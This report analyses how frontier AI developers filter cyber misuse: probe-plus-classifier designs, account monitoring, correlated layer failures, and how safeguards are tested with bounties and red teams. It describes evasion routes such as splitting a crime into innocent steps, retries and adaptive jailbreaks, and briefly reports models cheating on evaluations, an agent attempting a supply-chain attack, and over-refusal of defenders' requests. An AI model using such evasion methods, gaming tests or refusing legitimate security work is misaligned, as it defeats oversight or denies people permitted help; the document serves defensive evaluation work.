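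Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. First, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single odd word can push it up. Second, they made the training concentrate on the passages where the score is highest. Each training label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. With this change, the probe is not penalized for giving an innocent opening a low score.

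A probe is still a blunt instrument, and this one flagged more legitimate scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It therefore only chooses which conversations need a closer look. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines their scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated cases. The probe can be this sensitive because most of its false alarms use only a little computing and never reach the user.

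A probe fits only the model whose activations it was built on. OpenAI's activation classifiers work on the same principle as probes, and the company trains and tunes them separately for each model, so a successor such as GPT-6.2 Astra needs its own.

### The filter in Fable 5

Fable 5 applies this two-stage design to cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic said its probe escalated suspicious traffic, but by September it said the probe in Fable 5.1 escalated anything related to cybersecurity. If the new wording reflects a real change, the classifier now checks more traffic, which takes more compute but makes a disguised attack less likely to get past the probe.

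To build the training data, Anthropic first collected conversations that broke its cyber rules, then created variations that imitated the kinds of jailbreak it feared most. It then had automated red teams attack the system, added their attacks to the data and repeated the process, so that the classifier learns from attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. But the classifier may fit these automated attacks too closely and do less well against a person who tries something different.

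The company also gave more weight to long agentic tasks because it believes these make widespread abuse possible. An agent that works for hours can do much of an attacker's work, while an answer to one question leaves most of it to the attacker. This choice presumably makes the filter somewhat weaker on single questions, and in early outside tests, single questions did get past it more easily than long tasks.

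The system card reports how quickly the filter reacted in one test, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, on average after 27 turns (steps of the agent's work). Sessions could last up to 300 turns, so the filter usually stepped in fairly early. Still, a user would have had an average of 27 turns of help from the stronger model, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the work had got by then. The sessions were also undisguised, which makes them easier to catch than a real attacker's.

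The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company says the safeguards are equally robust. Blocks could fall without weakening the safeguards if the classifier has become better at telling attackers from programmers. But a more lenient threshold would also reduce blocks, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the safeguards are as robust as before.

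### The filter in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system also has a stage that uses little compute and one that uses more, but it divides the work differently. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks every conversation only for whether its subject is cybersecurity or biological and chemical risk. If so, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to identify which threat on OpenAI's list a response belongs to, if any, and to block high-risk responses.

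Lying about their purpose doesn't help criminals evade a topic check, because a criminal who poses as a defender is still talking about hacking. Like any hacking filter, the check would miss the North Korean job fraud. It also sends a lot of innocent security work to the reasoner, which is slower.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI added activation classifiers that monitor the model while it writes. If the internal signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm and resumes the text if it doesn't, so a false alarm from the classifiers only delays an innocent user's answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra launched with these classifiers, but Luna, the cheapest of the three, did not. Astra also has them.

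OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of examples, many of them borderline. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. These percentages don't estimate how many real attacks get through, since most real requests are easier to classify. The gap is consistent with the dual-use problem.

### After a flag

When Fable 5 launched, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested its fallback with authorised, multi-step exploitation work. O'Reilly told the Australian Computer Society's magazine that the model handed every turn to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead added an option in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, that lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

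With a fallback, a criminal still gets whatever help the weaker model provides. Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request. This is fair to honest customers, who would otherwise not know which model had answered, but it also shows an attacker which attempts failed.

The next layer covers the account. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI can send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict the account's cyber abilities, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against a user even without clear evidence of malicious intent. The higher-risk accounts that face Astra's stricter limits also get monitors that use more context.

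Many people reach a model through another company's app, where thousands of users may share one API account. OpenAI lets the company attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. The identifier is optional, and its reliability depends on the company that assigns it.

Finally, investigators can examine old conversations for patterns of misuse. This causes no delay for users and can cover weeks of activity at once, but it comes too late to stop the first crime. It also requires the developer to keep the data. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable came with a 30-day retention requirement. An offender who is banned can also open another account.

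### What two layers catch together

A two-stage filter that blocks a conversation only when both stages flag it can miss harmful conversations that one stage alone would have caught. In a hypothetical filter, the probe flags 98% of harmful conversations, the classifier flags 97%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 harmful conversations, the probe escalates 9,800 and the classifier blocks 97% of those, or 9,506. The filter therefore catches about 95%, less than either stage alone. Developers accept this loss because the arrangement takes little compute and produces far fewer false positives.

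Combining the probe and classifier scores, as Cunningham and colleagues do, can recover some of the loss, since a very high probe score can outweigh a borderline classifier score. It can't help with a conversation that scored below the probe's threshold, because that conversation is never sent to the classifier.

Other layers back each other up, so either one is enough to stop an attack. For example, a model may refuse a request that the filter missed. If refusal training misses 2% of attacks, the filter misses 3%, and their failures are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of attacks.

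Real layers tend to fail on the same attacks. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the failures, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If the layers' failures have a modest correlation of 0.3, the layers miss about 78 attacks in 10,000, thirteen times as many as they would if their failures were independent. In the worst case, the filter misses every attack that refusal training misses, and 200 in 10,000 get through.

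OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 contain a real example. On the difficult cyber cases, its monitoring system caught 74.9% from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If these checks failed independently, at least one would catch 94.9% of cases. The overall figure was 80.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, but because it is higher than the other two, it presumably counts a case as caught if either check caught it. On that reading, the system missed 19.4% of cases instead of the 5.1% expected from independent checks, and the correlation between the two checks' failures was about 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the same system performed both checks on the same conversations.

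Layers are likely to share blind spots if they learned from the same examples or apply the same policy, so developers try to make them differ. OpenAI, for example, trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers, even though all had learned from the same kind of data, so combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers.

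Attackers also make failures correlated, because they reuse whatever works. A 3% miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average, so it is little reassurance against someone who has already found an attack that gets through and can repeat it.

### Crimes split into harmless-looking steps

Many parts of a cybercrime are ordinary programming or administration. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files, copies them to another machine and deletes old versions, much as backup software does with its user's own files. An offender can therefore ask for the parts one at a time without making a request that looks criminal, and a filter that checks each request separately will allow them all.

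The layers offer some defence within one conversation. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 accounts for the combined harm its answers could do, for instance when a user assembles a guide to avoiding detection by asking innocent-looking questions. The exchange classifier assesses each answer in context. When the security firm 10a Labs tested Fable-style safeguards on a ransomware task, it found that they detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared, by which point the user already had those pieces.

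OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 gives a reason for optimism about blocking long tasks. Serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's work multiplies. In a hypothetical 30-turn task where each turn has an independent 10% chance of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one flag is about 96%. But the argument depends on the steps looking suspicious. If splitting the task cuts the chance per turn to 1%, the chance of at least one flag falls to about 26%. A universal jailbreak would also defeat the argument, because it works on every turn.

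Long sessions are also harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues measured their probe's accuracy on conversations cut off at 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words, and a coding agent can easily exceed that in an afternoon. A filter that reads only the recent part of a session may miss how the work began, but repeatedly reading the whole session takes a lot of compute.

The problem gets worse when an offender starts a new conversation for each step. OpenAI lists this among the threats to Astra, noting that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. It has automated systems that look for patterns across conversations, and its monitors take in more context for high-risk accounts. But an account gets that extra scrutiny only once it looks risky, which may never happen if the offender splits the work carefully from the start.

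Some requests are hard to link to one another. Astra has a separate monitor that checks whether the model itself is acting without permission. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so this monitor can't link them or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor that lacked such an identifier would have the same problem. Activity spread across several accounts is even harder to link, and if the offender does part of the work with another company's model or an open-weight one, no single developer can see all of it.

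An offender who splits a task has to know which pieces the crime needs, request them in a form that works and put them together. The model can't plan the attack, because the user has to hide the attack's purpose from it. A novice who depends on the model for that knowledge therefore loses most of the benefit, whereas a skilled attacker who mainly wants to save labour loses much less.

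## Designing a test that means something

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic expects the model's cyber classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It does not claim that the model's safeguards are unbreakable. This modest claim can be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can repair a gap once it learns of one.

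The claim is testable because it includes an attacker and a duration, but it is vague. "Several days" could mean three or nine, and one expert might fail where a team of ten would succeed. It is also unclear whether completing a single task would disprove the claim or whether only a universal jailbreak would. A stricter version might predict that no team of five experienced red-teamers, working 40 hours each, will find a technique that unblocks more than half of a fixed set of tasks. People could then agree on whether the prediction had failed.

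OpenAI set a different kind of requirement for Astra. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious actors from using the model to write exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. This requirement describes the harm more precisely than Anthropic's does, but it puts no limit on the attacker's skill or time. No number of failed attacks could show that the safeguards meet it, although a single success would arguably show that they don't.

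The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps, starting with a statement of the claim to be tested. The developer turns its usage policy into a requirement, names the threat actors it has in mind and states its assumptions. It then lists its safeguards, including those that keep people from accessing the model and those that keep the defences working over time. The third step is to gather evidence, and the institute wants third parties to do this or at least assess the results. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are together sufficient. The steps set no pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and still choose an easy test.

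### Tasks the model could do if nothing stopped it

When an attacker fails to get a model to write ransomware, either the safeguards blocked the work or the model couldn't do it. Anthropic tried to rule out the second explanation by making each test task easy enough that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete it. Fable 5 is stronger than both, so a failure is most likely due to a refusal or a block. The tasks cover exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms (malware that spreads by itself), and compromising a target system. Some take only a few tool calls and others take long interactions.

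A control run can reduce the doubt left by "usually". Suppose an attacker completes 80% of the tasks on a model without safeguards and 4% on the same model with them. The safeguards account for nearly all of the difference. If the attacker completes only 8% without safeguards, the same 4% is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic did something similar by running its automated attacker on Opus 4.6, which has no blocking cyber safeguards, and the attacker completed most of the tasks.

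Results on easy tasks are good evidence about blocking in general but weaker evidence about the abilities that make Fable 5 more dangerous than its predecessors. If Opus 4.6 can do a task, a criminal gains little by tricking Fable 5 into doing it. A fuller set would add tasks that only the strongest models can do, with Mythos 5 as the control.

Control runs are also risky because they use a capable model with its protections off. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one of its partners. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Testers therefore have to check for themselves that the model is isolated before they start.

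Public tasks also become less reliable over time, because their answers can end up in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had been trained on the answers, so the company built a new set of tasks from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Safeguard tests have a similar problem if the developer trained its classifier on the test tasks, because the classifier may recognise those tasks but miss others like them.

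The tasks should also resemble what criminals do. The kinds of task that Anthropic names match the preparation and malware-writing that dominated activity on its 832 banned accounts. They do not obviously include sorting stolen records or setting ransoms, which the extortionist GTG-2002 also used Claude to do.

Another approach is to pick requests that have no innocent reading. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which presents a ranking of safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, does this. Its cyber section has 72 requests. Half are technical and have harmful content even if the user states no bad intention, and half are less technical but plainly malicious. Outside experts checked that the technical requests were viable and hard to pass off as legitimate. Using only clearly harmful requests makes grading less ambiguous, but it leaves out the dual-use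 work that criminals can most easily disguise. The ranking also covers only written answers in a chat, whereas the most worrying offenders used agents to do the work.

Testers need a more systematic way to decide the right outcome for dual-use tasks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging a request by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. If two testers disagree about whether a model should help with a port scan, they can then see if they disagree about the harm or the benefit.

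### The harmless half of the test

A filter that blocks every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) guards against this by pairing each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about repeating a famous 1950 robbery with modern technology, and the harmless one is about the robbery's history.

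For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. A panel of AI models then answered these questions by majority vote. Each tested model received a risk score based on these answers and an over-refusal score based on the harmless prompts. Both scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

The models are long out of date, but their scores show why a test needs to measure both risk and over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a somewhat better risk score than OpenAI's o1 (14.09 versus 21.69), but its over-refusal score was about four times as high (21.8 versus 5.2). DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless prompt (0.06) and had the worst risk score of all (78.05).

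Knight and colleagues left offensive cyber operations out of FORTRESS because they found the harm hard to assess automatically and the dual-use cases hard to separate. They included 67 prompts on fraud and 30 on privacy violations and scams. FORTRESS therefore covers some of the crimes that Anthropic handles with systems other than its cyber classifiers.

Pairing is harder for dual-use cyber requests because the legitimate and malicious versions can have the same wording. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) uses the setting to distinguish them. Its benchmark places agents in government, healthcare, power-grid and transport settings, where its designers thought a model should always refuse offensive work. Most models were capable of the work, and whether they refused depended almost entirely on the user's request and very little on the target. A test that varies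 only the wording would miss this weakness. The "always refuse" rule is debatable, however, because hospitals and power companies also hire penetration testers, and Anthropic's highest access tier exists partly for them.

The harmless requests in a test should come from real security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition, in which all the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Testers who write harmless prompts about everyday programming will probably underestimate how often models refuse defenders' requests.

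In September, Anthropic began reporting two kinds of results separately for Fable 5.1. "Coverage" tests measure which kinds of cyber work the safeguards block or allow, including secure coding, and "robustness" tests measure how well the safeguards withstand attack. This is useful because a filter can block and allow the right requests when people ask plainly, yet still fail when someone disguises a request.

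### What the attacker may do

In two tests of Fable-style safeguards, Anthropic gave the attacker very different powers. One was a bug bounty for jailbreaks, which it runs with the red-teaming company Gray Swan. The other used an automated attacker based on a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse.

| Condition | People in the bug bounty | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Little, because they had no API access | Full, for up to 400 turns |
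| Going back after a block | Not possible | Possible, and it could also start again |
| Help from other models | Allowed, if the target did the key intellectual work | Built in, since another model ran the attack |
| Tasks | Could include long chains of work | Short tasks |

Criminals can usually start a new conversation after a block, so a contest that forbids retries makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Unlimited retries can make them look weaker, because a real developer might restrict the account after the tenth suspicious attempt. A realistic test would allow retries, apply the normal account penalties and count how many accounts each attacker used up.

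The rule about other models is sensible. If another model writes the exploit and Fable 5 only tidies it up, the result doesn't measure access to Fable 5's abilities. But a capable criminal may need just one difficult piece from the strongest model and do the rest elsewhere, and the rule could exclude that case.

Testers also need to decide how much the attacker knows. Anthropic and OpenAI have published outlines of their filters, and Fable 5 users can see when they have been blocked, so testers should assume the attacker has at least that information. Giving the attacker the classifier's internal scores as well would make the test harsher than most real attacks. Security engineers often accept a harsher test because details leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy can then fail suddenly.

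In a test, attackers who can adapt matter more than a long list of fixed attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers many kinds of harm, found that fixed disguises almost never worked and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. FAR.AI's ranking deliberately leaves out adaptive attacks because of their cost, so it sets a minimum standard. A model that fails it has a serious problem, but one that passes may still be vulnerable.

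Finally, testers should attack the product the public will get. Most of Anthropic's outside testers worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5. The public bounty used the same classifier but a different probe, so a technique that fails on one model might work on the other.

### Deciding what counts as success

The choice of grader can greatly change a test's result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent models the same harmful requests several times. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%. An AI model that judged the content of the answers put it at 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading suggested 42%. Checking only for refusal phrases can overstate success because a model can avoid those phrases and still give the attacker nothing useful.

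Timm and colleagues used three automated graders. One scored how fully the answer complied, another whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. The researchers checked the graders against 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes.

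They missed fewer in cybersecurity, 11.4%. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, which is 54 of the 72 cyber requests. At that miss rate, a technique would have to work on about 84% of the requests to be measured at 75%, so some techniques that meet the threshold may not be counted as universal.

When the task is to produce a working program, testers can run the program instead of asking an AI model to judge it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades each attempt this way. For example, to prove that it can read protected memory, an exploit has to return a secret number that the grader has just placed there. The grader repeats the check with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. It rejected 429 such submissions in the main test.

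These precautions are worthwhile because models often take shortcuts. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mechanical grading works for exploits, but no program can determine whether a ransom note would frighten a hospital into paying.

A working result may still be of little use to a criminal. Under Anthropic's draft system for rating jailbreaks, an output that existing scanners could provide counts as no gain.

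### Comparing the measures

Published tests summarise their results in several ways, and a model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on fixed prompts | Prompts that the model declines | Attackers can change their prompts |
| Share of tasks completed | Criminal tasks that the attacker finishes | Depends on the tasks and the attacker's budget |
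| Hours to a universal jailbreak | Work needed to find a technique that unblocks most tasks | Depends on the testers' skill and preparation |
| Success by attacker budget | Chance of success after 1, 10, 100 or more attempts | Expensive to measure for large budgets |

Refusal rates, such as OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra, are easy to collect and to measure again on the next model. But a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same prompt every time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that, when asked again, a model gave harmful answers to some requests it had refused once.

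The share of tasks completed is closer to what a criminal wants, especially for agents. It also gives credit to safeguards that stop a long job halfway. But it usually counts a success on the first try the same as one that took every permitted attempt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives a success less credit the more steps it took. This score combines how often attacks succeed with how much effort they take, so when it changes, a reader can't tell which of the two is responsible.

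Hours are the most intuitive measure and the closest to Anthropic's claim, but they are hard to compare. A team may arrive with a technique it spent months developing, or it may spend most of its time adapting its software to a new kind of test. UK AISI cited the latter problem when it warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 did not measure how robust the safeguards were relative to others. A thousand hours of work by many beginners also differs greatly from a thousand hours by one expert team that builds on its own discoveries.

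The most informative result is a curve showing how success grows with the attacker's budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons let each attack keep its original settings, so one method may have far more attempts than another. Giving every method the same number of calls to the target model removes that advantage.

Timm and colleagues express the budget in dollars. In simplified form, if testing one candidate jailbreak costs *c* and a share *q* of candidates are universal, an attacker can expect to pay *c*/*q* to find a universal one. For weapons and cyber requests combined, this came to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. When the researchers found no universal jailbreak, as with Fable 5, they could give only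 a lower limit on the cost.

### What repeated attempts and failures prove

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a jailbreak works on average once in 1,000 attempts (*p* = 0.1%), an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts (*n* = 1,000) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). An attacker who can automate 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance. A test that doesn't let testers automate their attempts may therefore miss a weakness that a script would find overnight.

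The formula applies to an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) deals with the opposite case, in which an attack counts only if it works on all *n* attempts, so the chance of success is *p*^*n*. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. The first case fits someone who wants one exploit, while someone whose agent must get past the filter at every step of a long intrusion, with no chance to retry, is closer to the second.

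Averages can also hide differences between tasks. If every task has a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts per task would complete about 63% of the tasks. If instead one task in ten has a rate of 1% and the rest are impossible, the average is still 0.1%, but the same attacker would complete only about 10%. Testers should therefore publish results for each task.

When nobody succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A common way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask which value of *p* would produce *n* failures in a row only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

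*p* = 3/*n*

In the private part of Anthropic's bug bounty, people made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 without a success. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were at that limit, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even that limit assumes that the 2,000 submissions were independent, which they surely weren't, since one person may submit 50 variations on a single bad idea. If 40 people with very different abilities had made all the submissions, it might be fairer to treat the result as 40 failures, which would raise the limit to a success rate of about 7% per person. The limit also covers only attackers like those tested, under the same restrictions, so it doesn't apply to a state agency with a new method or a criminal with API access.

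Even a low success rate can mean many working attacks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with 1,000 combinations of known techniques, chosen at random from more than 100 million, and found no universal jailbreak. If the sample was representative, the rule of three implies that up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, could still work.

### Fable 5 on ExploitBench

The 410 ExploitBench sessions appear to be five attempts at each flaw in two set-ups, one of which urged the model to continue if it stopped early. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the sessions, after 27 turns on average. How much protection this gave depends on what the model had delivered in each session before it was flagged.

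Lee and Brumley's benchmark divides an exploit into 16 achievements, starting with running the faulty code and making it crash. The model must then gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, reach memory outside it, and finally run code of its choice. The researchers recorded when each model first reached each level. The closest comparison to Mythos 5 is Mythos Preview, a slightly weaker predecessor. Among the runs that reached each level, Mythos Preview first ran the faulty code after an average of 63 turns, gained some control inside the sandbox after 139 and got beyond the sandbox after 206.

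Its successful attacks were faster. On the flaws it fully exploited, it had its first tools for manipulating memory within roughly 40 turns and finished between turns 110 and 200. So by turn 27, a typical session had probably produced an analysis of the flaw and some early experiments, perhaps a crash, but not a finished exploit. Mythos 5 may work somewhat faster than its predecessor.

The average can hide only a limited number of late flags. If more than about a quarter of the flagged sessions had reached turn 110, the average would have been above 27. Most sessions therefore stopped well before even a fast attack would have finished. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the turn of each flag, the achievements up to that point, and what happened in the three sessions that the safeguards missed.

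After a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 usually takes over and may be able to build on what the stronger model, Fable 5, has already done. Because the classifiers fired so consistently, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8 and published no separate cyber capability scores for it. Testers could check that inference directly by letting Fable 5 start each exploit, letting Opus 4.8 finish it after the flag, and comparing the result with Opus 4.8 working alone. On its own, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 achievements, against 10.75 for Mythos 5.

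The same delay would matter more for crimes that take fewer steps. Some of Anthropic's own test tasks take only a few tool calls, so a classifier that needed 27 turns to trigger would do so only after the task was finished. A plain request for ransomware may well trigger the classifier at once, but the ExploitBench average is not evidence of that.

### Whether tests capture real crime

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) doubt that such tests measure the right thing. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they argue that risk depends on what could go wrong, how often it happens and how much damage it does. A benchmark shows what could go wrong and gives a partial idea of how often. Whether criminals will adopt a method depends on other things, such as whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection.

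Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They suspect that writing the email was never the difficult part. They also criticise benchmarks for using prompts that no real attacker would type and for failing to check whether the answers would work. When they tested models on 100 questions that were more realistic, the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and they judged the risk of this kind of assistance to be moderate.

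Part of this criticism is now out of date. GTG-2002 and the 832 banned accounts are evidence that criminals have adopted AI agents, and of what they use them for. Tests like ExploitBench check whether the result works. Models are also far more capable than the assistants of early 2025, so a finding of moderate accuracy no longer matters much.

The critics, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, also left a gap in their own questions. They sorted the questions by the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, and none involved lateral movement, which was the strongest marker of danger among the 832 accounts of real offenders. A realistic task set should therefore be revised regularly as investigators learn more about offenders.

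A test of one model can't show how many crimes its safeguards prevent. If Fable 5's safeguards withstand days of attacks but another capable model's can be broken for less than $100, many criminals will use the other model.

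## Attacking the safeguards with human experts

Developers have three main ways to get people to attack their safeguards. They can hire specialist companies, offer prizes for jailbreaks, or give a government institute access. Anthropic used all three on Fable 5, and the results seem to conflict. People in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, whereas testers at UK AISI got answers to prohibited questions within a few hours.

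### Hired specialists

A hired team can work on one system for weeks, and the developer can direct the team to the tasks that matter most. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026, and they tested it for more than a month. They had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew the company's policies and could adapt their old attacks. OpenAI fixed weaknesses as the teams reported them. It says it had dealt with every finding by launch, but it did not publish how many there were.

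Using the same team for every release saves time, but the team may keep looking where it succeeded before. It also depends on the developer for its next contract. That dependence is a reason to use other testers as well, though it doesn't necessarily make the team lenient, since a developer would find it hard to justify paying a red team that never finds anything.

Hired teams need a clear definition of success and an account that works like the real product. Anthropic pointed its contractors to example tasks that it wanted the safeguards to block. A developer can also show a trusted team how the safeguards reacted to each attempt, which would be hard to do in a public contest.

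A developer that hires two teams can learn more by keeping them apart at first. Suppose one team finds 10 jailbreaks, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team has rediscovered 40% of the first team's list, so it presumably finds about 40% of all the jailbreaks there are. Its 8 finds then imply a total of about 20, of which the two teams together have found 14. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ jailbreaks and *m* of them overlap, then

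estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. For jailbreaks, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap between their findings.

### Prizes for jailbreaks

A bug bounty attracts people the developer would never have thought to hire, and the developer pays only for success. One of Anthropic's earlier public contests had eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, and four teams won a total of $55,000. One team passed all the levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a nearly universal one. The other two needed several different jailbreaks.

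Successful attempts were therefore rare. If universal jailbreaks turn up once in 300,000 attempts on average, a contest with 100,000 attempts has about a 72% chance of producing none (e^(−1/3)). This rate may not apply to the Fable 5 contest, which used different safeguards, different tasks and perhaps a different way of counting attempts, but 100,000 failures are still weaker evidence against a universal jailbreak than they seem.

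Prizes can also fail to attract effort. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the filters that kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a skilled tester thinks 40 hours of work would give a 2% chance of winning the full prize. The expected pay is $500, or $12.50 an hour, and ordinary work would pay better. The stronger a system looks, the fewer skilled testers attack it, and the developer may mistake their absence for further evidence of strength. Anthropic seems to have run into this problem with Fable 5. The private part of its bounty was so difficult that the company continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep participants engaged.

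Bounties can stay open after a model's release. Anthropic runs a standing bounty through the platform HackerOne, partly to give people who come across a jailbreak one legitimate place to report it, and later added a programme there for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This lets the company examine a finding before criminals read about it. Researchers' public claims are harder to assess. In a case that Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek, Anthropic looked at a researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public, but the company was judging its own product.

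### Government institutes

UK AISI has no product to sell and can test several companies' models with the same staff. It tested Fable 5 by combining manual and automated jailbreaking with probing by cybersecurity experts. The combination is useful because someone skilled at jailbreaking may get a model to write something that looks like an exploit but be unable to tell whether it is any good.

The institute depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). More time before release would help, since UK AISI had to publish interim results on Fable 5 while its testing continued.

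The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the two jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A model's capabilities are a separate question from how well its developer's safeguards hold.

Testers who receive powerful models also have to contain them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) and tightened the security of its evaluations. A developer that gives outside testers an unprotected model needs to check the testers' facilities as well as their skills.

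### The Fable 5 campaign

Most of the testers used Anthropic's set of offensive tasks, which older models could usually complete. The table lists the results Anthropic published, except UK AISI's. The bounty figures cover the period up to early June 2026.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
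| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
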